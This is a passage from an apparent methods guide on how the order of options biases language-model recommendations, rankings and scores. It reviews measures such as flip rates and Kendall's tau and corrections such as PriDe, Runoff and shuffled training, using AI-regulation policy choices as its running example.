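*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* deals with similar subjects but avoids this problem by shuffling its five options for every run. Claude slightly favoured whichever option was listed first. Most of the difference came from the option listed second, which got 18.8% of the answers.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) used longer lists. Each of its 2,182 dilemmas has ten possible responses, one for each of ten groups of cultures, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia. The researchers rotated the responses so that each group's answer appeared in each position almost equally often, and collected 36,977 answers from 17 models. The dilemmas are cultural rather than policy choices, but like policy choices, they have no answer key.

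The researchers called the position bias negligible because Cramér's V was between 0.05 and 0.09 for every group, below the 0.10 threshold they had set for a small effect. Cramér's V is 0 when the answers are spread evenly across all positions and 1 when the imbalance is as large as possible.

The same data show a larger effect in first place. If position made no difference, each group's response would get 10% of its wins from first place. The Confucian Asian response got 15.6%, and nine of the ten groups' responses got more than 10%. Cramér's V is low because it covers all ten places, and most of them were close to even. The results also combine 17 models, whose opposite leanings may have cancelled out. For someone whose favourite policy is listed first in a briefing paper, the share of wins from first place is more informative than Cramér's V.

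### Why strong preferences resist reordering

Reordering the options hardly changed GPT-5's choices on two of the seven business questions and changed them a good deal on the other five. Its order bias may have been just as strong on those two. In the formula from *BayesJudge*, reversing two options multiplies or divides the odds of choosing one of them by a fixed factor, which changes the probability of choosing it much more when the choice is close than when it is lopsided.

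Suppose that reversing the options divides the odds of the favoured strategy by 2.5 (all the figures in this example are invented).

| Share for the favoured strategy before | Odds before | Odds after | Share after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 37.5% | 22.5 points |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 39.6 to 1 | 97.5% | 1.5 points |

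The same bias produces a fall of nearly 19 points on one question and less than 2 on another. The published results are therefore consistent with GPT-5's bias being equally strong on all seven questions, though this doesn't prove that it was.

The contrast is sharper at temperature 0 because the model gives its leading answer nearly every time. That answer changes in only the first of the three rows.

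An average effect size therefore depends heavily on which questions the researcher asked, because the same model will look stable on one-sided questions and erratic on close ones. This is a good reason to report flips for each question and to be wary of applying an average from business strategy to AI regulation.

A model's preference can also stay the same when the options are reordered and still be bad advice. GPT-5 recommended distinctive products over low prices in almost every prompt and for almost every company. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded by competing on price, and they suspect the model learned its preference from ideas popular in business writing.

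### Results on separate scales

The studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. The second column of the table gives the value each measure would take if order made no difference.

| Measure | Value without an order effect | Study and models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that flip when two policies change places | 0%, apart from random variation | Fuentes-Jofre and Candia: Gemma 4-12B, Qwen3-32B, Ministral 3-14B | 12.3% to 31.2% |
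| The same, after clarifying the political scale | 0%, apart from random variation | Fuentes-Jofre and Candia: Qwen3-32B | 25.5% (Chile), 37.5% (France), 43.1% (Brazil) |
| Answers that are A, with both orders counted equally | 50% | Fuentes-Jofre and Candia: the same three models, France and Brazil | 36.3% to 63.6% |
| Fall in the likelihood of the favoured strategy after reversal | 0 | Romasanta and colleagues: GPT-5 | 19% (points or proportion unclear); under 2% in two of seven areas |
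| Answers on the first of five lines | 20% | *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*: Claude | 22.1% |
| One response's wins that come from the first of ten places | 10% | *CCD-Bench*: 17 models combined | 15.6% for Confucian Asia |

Only the first two rows are flip rates. As with the pooled figure, a score near the neutral value in the third or fifth row is weak evidence of stability.

None of these studies asked a model to choose between ways of governing AI, and nobody appears to have published a test of order effects on such choices. The closest evidence is about people. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose the first of two proposals for AI regulation 55.8% of the time. Gemma and Qwen showed a similar or somewhat larger lean on French and Brazilian policies, choosing A between 54% and 64% of the time, while Ministral leaned the other way. Because the proposals and tasks differed,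 the comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would choose among licensing, incident reporting, strict liability and voluntary commitments. For now, the official can find out only by running the test on her own list.

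## Full rankings, long lists and free-text recommendations

The tests so far mostly treat an answer as one choice from a short list. An official may instead ask a model to rank all four of her policies, pick the best of 160 proposals from a public consultation, or write a memo. She can still change the order of the options and compare the answers, but she needs other ways to measure how much the answers differ.

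### Comparing two rankings

The simplest measure is the *top-choice flip*, a change in which option the model ranks first. It reduces a ranking to a single choice, so the flip rate and the checks for random variation work as before. However, it doesn't capture changes below first place.

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a model ranks the policies L, R, S, V under one ordering and R, L, V, S under another (L is licensing, R incident reporting, S strict liability and V voluntary commitments). Four policies form six pairs. The two rankings disagree about L and R and about S and V, and agree about the other four pairs. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

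τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2, here one third, which is easier to explain to a minister.

Tau gives every pair the same weight. It would be 0.67 whether the model had swapped only L and R or only S and V. Only the first swap would change the recommendation, so the tester should report top-choice flips as well as tau.

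Neither measure shows which places in the list the model favours. To find out, she can calculate the *mean rank by starting place*, the average rank the model gives to the options listed in each place in the prompt. The table shows these averages for invented rankings under the neighbour-balanced set of four orderings.

| Order in the prompt | Model's ranking (invented) | Rank of line 1 | Rank of line 2 | Rank of line 3 | Rank of line 4 |
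|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, V, S | L, R, S, V | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| R, S, L, V | R, L, V, S | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| S, V, R, L | R, S, L, V | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| V, L, S, R | L, V, R, S | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.0 |

Each policy appears in each list position once, so every position would have an average rank of 2.5 if order made no difference. The first position averages 1.5. The top-ranked policy switches between licensing and incident reporting, and tau averages only 0.22 across the six pairs of rankings.

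She can also follow a single policy. *Improving LLM-powered Recommendations with Personalized Information* (2025) defines a measure that puts one item in each position in turn, records its rank each time, and averages the distances of those ranks from their mean. In the table, licensing ranks 1, 1, 2 and 3 from lines 1 to 4. Its mean rank is 1.75, and its ranks differ from that by 0.75 on average.

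Equal mean ranks don't prove that the rankings are stable, because opposite leanings can cancel out, as with positional skew. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports a similar problem in product recommendations. Its measures of ranking consistency agreed closely with each other but could diverge from a measure of how evenly the model treated starting positions. The paper concludes that more even treatment is not enough to make a ranking valid.

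An official who wants a shortlist may care most about which policies reach the top two. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) reports top-k agreement, which compares the items in the first k places, as well as tau and another rank correlation. In the table, licensing and incident reporting fill the top two places only under the first two orderings.

### Films, books and search results

Bito, Ren and He (2025) applied tau to lists of films and books in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They told LLaMA 3.3 70B what a person had liked before and asked it to rank candidates for that person twice, once with the candidates listed in a shuffled order and once with that order reversed.

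Tau between the two rankings averaged 0.67, 0.55 and 0.47 for lists of 10, 20 and 30 films, so about one pair in six switched order on the shortest lists and more than one in four on the longest. For books, the averages were 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47.

Random variation explains only part of this. Bito and colleagues also built ten-film lists that alternated popular and obscure titles, and they did not shuffle these lists between runs. The repeated runs therefore give an unplanned measure of how much the rankings vary when the order stays the same. Tau between them averaged 0.90, which means that about 5% of pairs changed places. Reversing the lists lowered tau to 0.63, or 18.5% of pairs.

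The bias can also come from training. Search engines sometimes use a language model to re-rank passages that a simpler program has found. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the relevant passage through 20 positions in the list and found that existing re-ranking models did worse when it came late. They point out that passages near the top of the lists in the training data are more often relevant, so a model can learn to favour the top.

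Their experiments support this. They trained one version of a model on unshuffled lists and another on randomly shuffled lists, then tested both on search results in the original order and in a shuffled order. Shuffling the results lowered the first version's average ranking score across ten collections from 50.2 to 40.3 out of 100, and the second's from 51.6 to 49.8. These were small models trained for one task, but the result makes it more plausible that a general model could learn from human writing that people list their favourite first.

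Qiao and colleagues also warn about how researchers score incomplete rankings. When a model leaves items out, researchers commonly add them at the bottom in the order the prompt listed them. This puts the prompt's order into the result even if that order didn't affect the model's ranking. With four policies, the tester can record the ranking as incomplete, or tie the missing policies for last place and count any pair of them as neither an agreement nor a disagreement.

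### When the list is long

Few officials compare 160 policies, but a consultation on AI regulation could easily bring in that many proposals, and asking a model to find the best one would save time. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's choices change as a list grows from 5 options to 160. Each task, such as choosing a medical diagnosis, had one correct answer, and they varied its position evenly across the list.

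As the lists grew, the models chose options from the beginning more often. The table shows where their answers fell in the diagnosis task with 160 options. An even spread would put 20% of the answers in each column.

| Model | First fifth of the list | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

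To test whether the models preferred low numbers or early positions, Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, with the highest number at the top. The models still increasingly preferred options near the top as the list grew, which points to a preference for position rather than label.

In another experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of 80 options without the correct answer and noted which wrong option it rated highest. They then inserted the correct answer at different places in the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model stuck with that wrong option.

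This seems to happen partly because the model becomes less sure of the right answer. The right answer's lead over the strongest wrong option shrank as the list grew, and in some cases the wrong option overtook it. Under the formula from *BayesJudge*, a bonus of the same size can decide the outcome more easily when the lead is smaller. The bonus for early places may also have grown, but the model's choices alone aren't enough to tell the two effects apart.

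Phi-4-mini got 85% of the diagnoses right with 5 options and 9% with 160. Prompt length does not explain the drop, because adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, with the options unchanged, never moved any model's accuracy by more than 8.5 points. On lists of 80, Phi-4-mini gave more attention to the later options but still chose mostly from the earlier ones, so attention is not a simple explanation either.

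Larger models do better, but GPT-5.4's diagnostic accuracy still fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. These figures don't show whether its errors also clustered near the top of the list, so an official who uses a model of that class should check.

Rotation still works if she moves blocks of proposals instead of single ones. She shuffles the 160 proposals once, cuts the list into five blocks of 32, and sends five prompts, moving the last block to the front each time. Every proposal then appears once in each fifth of the list. Qiao and colleagues use the same shuffle-and-rotate method to prepare training data. Because proposals within a block keep the same neighbours, she should repeat the test with a fresh shuffle.

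### Scoring a memo

Before counting flips, a tester has to record which option each memo recommends. If she decides what counts as a recommendation while reading, she may settle unclear cases in favour of the result she expects. She should therefore write the rule before reading the memos, for example that the recommended option is the policy the government should adopt now. Under this rule, she would record a memo that proposes incident reporting this year and licensing in two years as recommending incident reporting.

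Some memos will not name a single policy, and they need their own codes.

| Code | When to use it | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| One option | The memo tells the government to adopt one listed policy now | "The government should introduce licensing." |
| Combination | It recommends two or more listed policies together | "Adopt licensing alongside incident reporting." |
| Conditional | The choice depends on something the memo leaves open | "Choose licensing if the regulator can hire enough staff, and incident reporting if not." |
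| Outside the list | It recommends a policy that the prompt did not offer | "Fund independent safety research instead." |
| No recommendation | It describes the policies or declines to choose | "Each approach has strengths and weaknesses." |

The tester should keep all of these in the results, as she would with refusals. Suppose she collects 20 memos with licensing described first and 20 with incident reporting first. In the first set (all figures invented), 10 recommend licensing, 5 incident reporting and 5 both. In the second, 4 recommend licensing, 2 incident reporting and 14 both. Describing incident reporting first raised the share of combined recommendations from 25% to 70%. If she drops those memos, two thirds of the rest recommend licensing in each set, and the order seems to have no effect. She should also report changes from "licensing" to "both" separately from changes from "licensing"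 to "incident reporting", because the first is a smaller change in advice.

Whoever codes the memos should not know which ordering produced them. Even with the prompt removed, a memo could still reveal the ordering if it refers to "Option A" or discusses the policies in the order they appeared. The tester can replace the letters with policy names and give the coder only the passage that contains the recommendation. If the coder is a language model, the order of the codes in its instructions could bias its choice, so the tester should have it code a sample again with that order reversed.

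She should then code a sample by hand and compare. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* shows why each judgement needs its own check. Two language models independently coded 1,978 replies to arithmetic problems. Kappa was 0.96 for whether a reply had redone the calculation, but only 0.34 for whether the written calculation went all the way to the final step, where a third model settled the disagreements. For policy memos, the hard judgement will probably be whether a hedged memo still favours one policy, so the hand-coded sample should include many hedged memos.

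A few memos may remain impossible to code. The same study assigned all its invalid replies to one side and checked whether its main results kept their direction. Suppose, in another invented example, that licensing wins 14 of 20 memos when the prompt describes it first and 6 of 20 when it comes last, with 2 of the 20 unclear in each set. The assumption least favourable to an order effect counts the unclear memos against licensing in the first set and for it in the second. Licensing still falls from 70% to 40%, so the unclear memos can't account for the whole difference.

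### Order without a list

A prompt can impose an order on the options without listing them. The official might attach four briefing papers, one for each policy, or write a paragraph that opens with the case for licensing and mentions voluntary commitments three sentences later. If the AI system searches for documents itself, the search engine's ranking sets the order.

The test works the same way. She moves each briefing paper or description as a whole and leaves the question and all other text unchanged. She first needs to rewrite connecting phrases such as "a less burdensome alternative", as she would cross-references in a list. She should also keep each policy's arguments together, because splitting them would change how the prompt presents the case as well as where it appears.

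Even a free-text prompt can present the options in an order, through its closing instruction. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models judged whether a person's action in a short story was wrong or acceptable, and were then asked in a follow-up message to answer again. In one format, they replied freely and ended with a line giving the verdict. The instruction had to list both possible verdicts, so one came first.

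The researchers varied the order in which the prompt named the two verdicts and compared free replies with two other formats. Most models showed little effect, but gpt-5-mini favoured the first-named verdict by 15.8 percentage points when it replied freely. It favoured the last one by 12.9 points when the prompt listed the verdicts under letters, and by 23.3 points when the model had to answer yes or no. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, so the bias in the lettered format came from position.

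If an official finds a preference for the last option with a lettered prompt and then discounts the last policy in her memo prompt, she could therefore make the bias worse. The stories had only two verdicts and the free replies still ended in a fixed line, so the bias may differ again in a real policy memo. She needs to run the test in the format she will use.

### An agent that works down a list

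The largest order effect comes from a task that has little to do with judging merit. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) studied tool-using agents, which are language models that can look things up and take actions through other software. In the simulated customer-service tasks, an agent had to look through a customer's orders or flight reservations and could open either of two target records first without causing harm.

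They ran 40 such tasks with gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-3.8-flash, showing the account list in its original order and in reverse. The agents usually started at the top. In the retail tasks, gpt-5.6-luna began with the record at the top of the original list in 96.7% of runs, and in none when the list was reversed. Across the three models and two kinds of task, reversing the list cut the share of runs that began with the record originally listed first by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points.

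Someone who has to check two records and has no reason to prefer either will sensibly start with the first. This is harmless tie-breaking, so these figures do not predict how often policy advice will change with the order of the options. Licensing and incident reporting have different consequences, and an adviser who recommends whichever is listed first has failed to weigh them.

Li and colleagues also gave the agents written plans that said which record to open first. Changing the plan changed how often the agents opened a given record first by 96.7 to 100 percentage points, in either list order. The clear instruction overrode the order almost completely, but it left the agents nothing to judge. A model told to put safety before cost must still decide which policy is safest, and the order of the options could influence that decision.

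The habit of starting at the top could still affect policy advice if an agent reads the official's briefing papers before writing a memo. The agent might stop before opening the last paper, or read them all but give more weight to the first. In a separate set of complete retail and airline tasks, Li and colleagues compared plans that put one record first with plans that put the other first. Success rates differed by −7.7 to +5.1 points across groups, and none of these differences could be distinguished from zero. The samples were too small to rule out an effect that matters, and the tasks, unlike a policy memo, had a right outcome.

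## Corrections that use a single ordering

If a recommendation changes with the order of the options, the official can ask again under several orderings and combine the answers, but this multiplies the number of calls to the model. Other corrections keep the list in one order and change the prompt, the calculation that turns probabilities into an answer, or the model itself. The easiest of these take almost no effort to try, but most of them do little to reduce the bias.

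### Changing the prompt

An official might start by telling the model to ignore the order. Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. The spread in accuracy between letters, their measure of bias, rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC. When they asked the model to think step by step, the spread was 4.5 on MMLU and 3.4 on ARC. Didenko and colleagues cite an independent experiment on GPT-4 in which a notice about random order also failed.

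Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested more prompts on newer models. Six open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families graded texts with a rubric, a list of scores with a description of each. Choosing a score from this list resembles choosing an option. The researchers rotated the list and estimated the bonus a score gets from each position, on the same log-odds scale as the β in *BayesJudge*. The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of these bonuses, averaged over twelve combinations of model and dataset.

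| Prompt | Spread of the place bonuses | Compared with the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list of scores | 0.377 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 0.373 | 0.99 |
| Step-by-step check before scoring | 0.347 | 0.92 |
| Second look after seeing its own earlier score | 0.356 | 0.94 |
| Same descriptions in prose instead of a list | 0.455 | 1.21 |
| Two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale | 0.249 | 0.66 |

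A spread of 0.377 means that a position one standard deviation above average multiplies a score's odds by about 1.46. The reference points lowered this factor to 1.28, the only sizeable improvement, but the bias was still statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations. An official grading policies could try describing one measure that clearly deserves the top score and one that deserves the bottom score. She should then repeat her order test, as after any change to the prompt.

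Reasoning models also show this bias. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS at all three settings for how much it reasons before answering. When GPT-OSS-20B graded short stories, the chi-square statistic for uneven choices fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. More reasoning can reduce the bias considerably, but the effect differed between models and did not grow steadily with effort. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 left the bias about the same in all six models. All of these results concern scores on a rubric, so they are only a rough guide to how models rank policies.

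Changing the option labels also takes little extra compute. With gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, Zheng and colleagues found a spread of 5.5 points with plain capitals, 3.8 with the digits 1 to 4, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. On ARC, lower-case letters gave a smaller spread than plain capitals. These figures don't identify a neutral set of labels.

Deleting the labels worked far better for that model, but Zheng and colleagues advise against it because it usually lowers accuracy. Didenko and colleagues put the loss at 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Much of the loss comes from how researchers score open models without labels, by comparing the probability of each option's full text. When gpt-3.5-turbo wrote out its chosen option instead, its accuracy fell by 0.5 points on MMLU and rose by 0.6 on ARC. Asking a hosted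 model to reply with the policy's name is therefore a reasonable precaution, though it does not remove any preference for the policy listed first.

### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues propose measuring the preference and removing it by calculation. Their method, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"), assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the product of two quantities:

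observed probability of a letter ∝ preference for that letter × belief in the option that carries it

This "preference" combines label preference and position preference. PriDe doesn't need to separate them, because it removes both at once.

The method has four steps:

1. Take a small random sample of the questions, typically 5%, and ask each one under all the rotations.
2. For each sampled question, average the logarithms of each letter's probabilities over the rotations, then convert the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1.
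3. Average these results over the sampled questions to get one preference for each letter.
4. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

The second step works because every option is paired with every letter once. The options' merits therefore contribute equally to each letter's average, so any difference between those averages must come from the letter preference. The table shows this for one sampled question, using invented probabilities.

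| Ordering | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, S, V | 0.625 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| V, L, R, S | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| S, V, L, R | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.385 | 0.231 |
| R, S, V, L | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.357 |
| Converted average of the logarithms | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This imaginary model gives A twice the weight of any other letter. Suppose the other sampled questions show the same preference, and the official then asks once about a new country, with the policies in their usual order.

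| | A. Licensing | B. Incident reporting | C. Strict liability | D. Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability (invented) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Preference for the letter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Observed divided by preference | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Corrected probability | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The recommendation moves from licensing to incident reporting. In real tests, Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence, and that the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two choices. More answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

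With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 calls per question. This is useful for someone with thousands of similar questions. An official with a single question gains nothing, because once she has asked it under all four rotations, she can combine the answers directly. To use PriDe on one new question, she would need to have already measured the model's preference on similar ones.

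### Where PriDe breaks down

PriDe uses the probability of each letter, which commercial models available over the internet rarely provide, according to Didenko and colleagues. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues collected 100 answers to each prompt and used each letter's share as an estimate. This is expensive, and the estimates are rough: if a letter's true probability is 40%, its share in 100 answers will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The tester has to sample above temperature 0 and, if a letter never appears, add a small amount to every count, because zero has no logarithm.

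The correction can also fail to change the answer when the model gives one letter nearly all the probability. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B questions with 20 options and sorted the questions by how sure the model was when it judged each option separately. In the least certain group, shuffling the list changed more than a third of the answers, yet the model gave its leading letter an average probability of about 93%. Even if one rival held the remaining 7%, the correction would change the answer only if the model's preference for the leading letter were more than 13 times its preference for the rival's letter.

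A more basic weakness is that PriDe uses one average preference for every question. Suppose a model doubles the weight of A on half the questions and the weight of D on the other half. The average preference is then 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D. Dividing by it adjusts A and D equally, so whichever of the two the model favors on a question keeps its twofold advantage over the other.

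Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, found signs of this problem. As a baseline, they trained a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters, the same kind of system as JEV. They tried eight corrections on it, using exam questions, customer request classification and web-browsing tasks. They measured the *accuracy drop*, the average accuracy over the tested orderings minus the share of questions the model answered correctly under all of them. When they applied PriDe to list positions instead of letters, the average drop rose from 10.4 to 12.5 points.

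Most of the harm came from three small datasets with long lists. Two of these had 200 questions each, so PriDe had to estimate preferences for 60 places in one dataset and 151 in the other from a 5% sample of ten questions. On MMLU, which has four options like the official's list, the drop barely changed, from 9.1 to 9.3 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the baseline's sensitivity came mainly from effects specific to each question. They had trained the baseline on data in which the correct answer was equally common in every place, which may have left little overall preference for PriDe to remove.

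PriDe should therefore be most useful when the positional skew is high and the questions are alike. Zheng and colleagues found that a positional preference measured on one exam subject worked reasonably well for correcting others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. They recommend measuring it again when the material changes. GPT-5.4-mini's preference reversed between Brocai and Becker's two sets of texts, so a correction measured on either set would have worsened the bias on the other.

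### Scoring each policy on its own

The official could also use *single-option scoring*, in which the model rates each policy in its own prompt without seeing the others. For example, the model might rate from 1 to 5 how well licensing would reduce serious harm from frontier AI. The order of the policies can't affect the ratings, because no prompt contains more than one policy.

The price is that the model can't compare them. Huang and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B by asking, for each option separately, whether it was the right answer. They scored the option by

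score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and took the option with the highest score. Accuracy over five datasets averaged 63.3%, about 5 points less than when the same models chose from an ordinary list. Those questions had correct answers, so the size of the loss may not carry over to policy advice, but the reason for it probably does. Strict liability may look excellent until one considers that licensing could prevent the same harm before anyone suffers it. Giving every prompt the same point of comparison, such as "compared with adopting no new policy", would help a little.

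The other drawback is that policies can tie. On a five-point scale, a model could easily give licensing 4, incident reporting 4, strict liability 3 and voluntary commitments 2. If the official's spreadsheet breaks the tie by putting the policy listed first on top, the order of her list determines the winner. She should report the tie or settle it by a rule that ignores the order, such as a second rating on cost.

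The yes/no score above produces fewer ties because it can take any value, but it needs token probabilities. If the model returns only text, an analyst can collect several ratings of each policy at a higher temperature and average them. Xu and colleagues found that this raised the correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's grades of short stories and people's grades from 0.22 to 0.31. They attribute the gain to the finer gradations in the averages, since the order bias had not shrunk.

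### The order of the rubric

Single-option scoring removes the list of policies, but the prompt often contains another list, the rubric. A study by Xu and colleagues, first released in February 2026, tested whether the order of the rubric's scores matters. It used five scores in ten orderings, with each score appearing in each place twice, so an unbiased model would choose from each place 20% of the time. When grading summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in last place 31.4% of the time and the one in first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the score in first place 27.8% of the time and the one in last place 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose from each place at close to equal rates.

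This bias can change the ranking even when every policy is scored with the same rubric in the same order. It has the most influence where the model gives two scores similar probabilities, so it can raise one policy's score and leave another's unchanged. Xu and colleagues ranked four texts per question by their average score under the ten rubric orders, and again by their average score when the usual order was repeated ten times. The top-ranked text differed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties, because repeating one order at temperature 0 mostly returns the same whole number, whereas averaging over ten orders gives fractions.

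A finer scale would also reduce ties, but it can increase the bias. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled when the rubric grew from five scores to nine. In five of the six models, the bias was weakest with three or five scores and stronger with two or nine.

The order of the criteria also affects scores. An official might ask a model to rate licensing on safety, cost and speed in a single prompt. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in such prompts and found that, in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, the criterion's score depended on its position. The gap between the best and worst positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and dataset, and reached 0.80 for one criterion. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt avoids this, but rating four policies on three criteria then takes twelve calls.

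*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric of 31 criteria to measure how strongly an AI bill or regulation emphasises five goals, such as national security and antitrust. Its main method turns passages of the policy and the definition of each criterion into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates how similar they are. It compares each criterion with the policy separately, so the order of the criteria can't affect the scores.

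Carvão and colleagues also gave the rubric to six commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using a fixed prompt that asked for scores on all the criteria together. They report no test of the order of the criteria and leave systematic variation of the prompt to future work. Their main conclusion is that these models concentrate their scores on a policy's most obvious theme. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 out of 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy. Order effects of the size Xu and colleagues measured could not produce a gap that wide, but they could account for smaller differences between models or between goals.

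The instrument's public prototype uses commercial models for scoring, so it is exposed to these effects in a way that the main method isn't. Both versions measure what a policy emphasises, not whether it is a good idea, so their scores are no substitute for a recommendation.

### Shortlisting before comparing

Huang and colleagues combine single-option scoring with direct comparison in Runoff, a method that needs no training. The model first scores each of the official's four policies alone, using the yes/no formula above. Runoff converts the scores into probabilities and keeps the fewest top-scoring policies that together hold at least 99% of the total, with a minimum of three. It sorts this shortlist by score and shows it to the model in every rotation, so that each policy occupies each place once. The policy with the highest average log probability across the rotations wins. Runoff never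 uses the order of the official's original list.

The researchers built up the method one step at a time on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. The flip rates come from one shuffle of the original list.

| Method | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring each option alone | 63.3% | 0% |
| Comparing the shortlist once, best-scoring option first | 67.3% | 0% |
| Comparing the shortlist once, in the original order | 68.3% | 15.8% |
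| Comparing the shortlist in every rotation (Runoff) | 69.0% | 0% |

The second row shows that always putting the best-scoring option first gives a flip rate of zero in an option permutation test, even though the model can still favour the first place. Sorting the policies alphabetically before sending them to the model would have the same effect. Shuffling the original list would never change the recommendation, but a model that prefers the first line would recommend whichever policy came first in the alphabet. A tester therefore has to find out whether a product reorders the options before taking a perfect score as evidence that the model has no bias.

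Runoff reduces this problem by rotating the shortlist, but it doesn't eliminate the model's sensitivity to order. Three policies can appear in six orders, and the rotations cover three of them. Another set of three orders might occasionally produce a different winner.

Even an option with almost no chance of winning can affect which of the others wins, depending on its place in the list. Dropping the weak options removes this effect. In lists of 20, Huang and colleagues shuffled only the options outside the model's top three and left those three where they were. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as shuffling the top three among themselves (14.0%). For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 7.2%. On the official's list, moving voluntary commitments might change whether the model chooses licensing or incident reporting.

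Runoff also worked with commercial decision systems. GPT-6 Luna's flip rate fell from 13.2% to zero, and its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.0%. On JEV and Mercury Decide, 0.9% and 1.4% of answers still changed, because these services can return different probabilities for identical requests. Accuracy fell slightly for Gemma 4 12B, which averaged 72.2% with Runoff and 73.0% with an ordinary list. Runoff's main weakness is with questions that require reasoning, where its shortlist more often leaves out the right answer.

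Runoff usually takes seven prompts for four policies, four for the scores and three for the comparisons. An official whose model returns only text could replace the yes/no score with a rating, as long as she keeps all tied policies on the shortlist together. This would be her own variation on Runoff, so she would have to test it.

### Training on shuffled lists

Someone who controls the model's training can try to remove the bias during training. The simplest way is to show the model each training question several times with the options in different orders. Liu and colleagues compared this with repeating the training data with the options in the same order, and with two changes to how the model processes the list. The figures are averages over their seven datasets.

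| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Two passes through the data, new order each time | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Four passes, new order each time | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Four passes, same order | 67.1% | 14.2 |
| Each option encoded apart from the question | 60.5% | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, added without retraining | 66.8% | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0.0 |

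Four passes in the same order made the model considerably more sensitive to order, and reshuffling prevented that. But the gain over the baseline was under one point. On the three datasets that differed most from the training material, average accuracy fell with each increase, from 59.5% to 58.7% to 57.1%. Liu and colleagues think repetition leads the model to memorise its training data, which offsets much of the benefit.

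Shuffling helped Qiao and colleagues' search-ranking models much more than it helped Liu and colleagues' models, perhaps because Qiao and colleagues' unshuffled data favoured the top of the list, whereas the correct answers in Liu and colleagues' data were already spread evenly. Huang and colleagues found that five open models trained specifically to choose from lists changed between 12.3% and 30.6% of their answers after a shuffle.

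None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which could reward a model directly for choosing the same option under different orderings. Such a reward would need a safeguard against models that earn it by always recommending the same policy.

### Models that read the options separately

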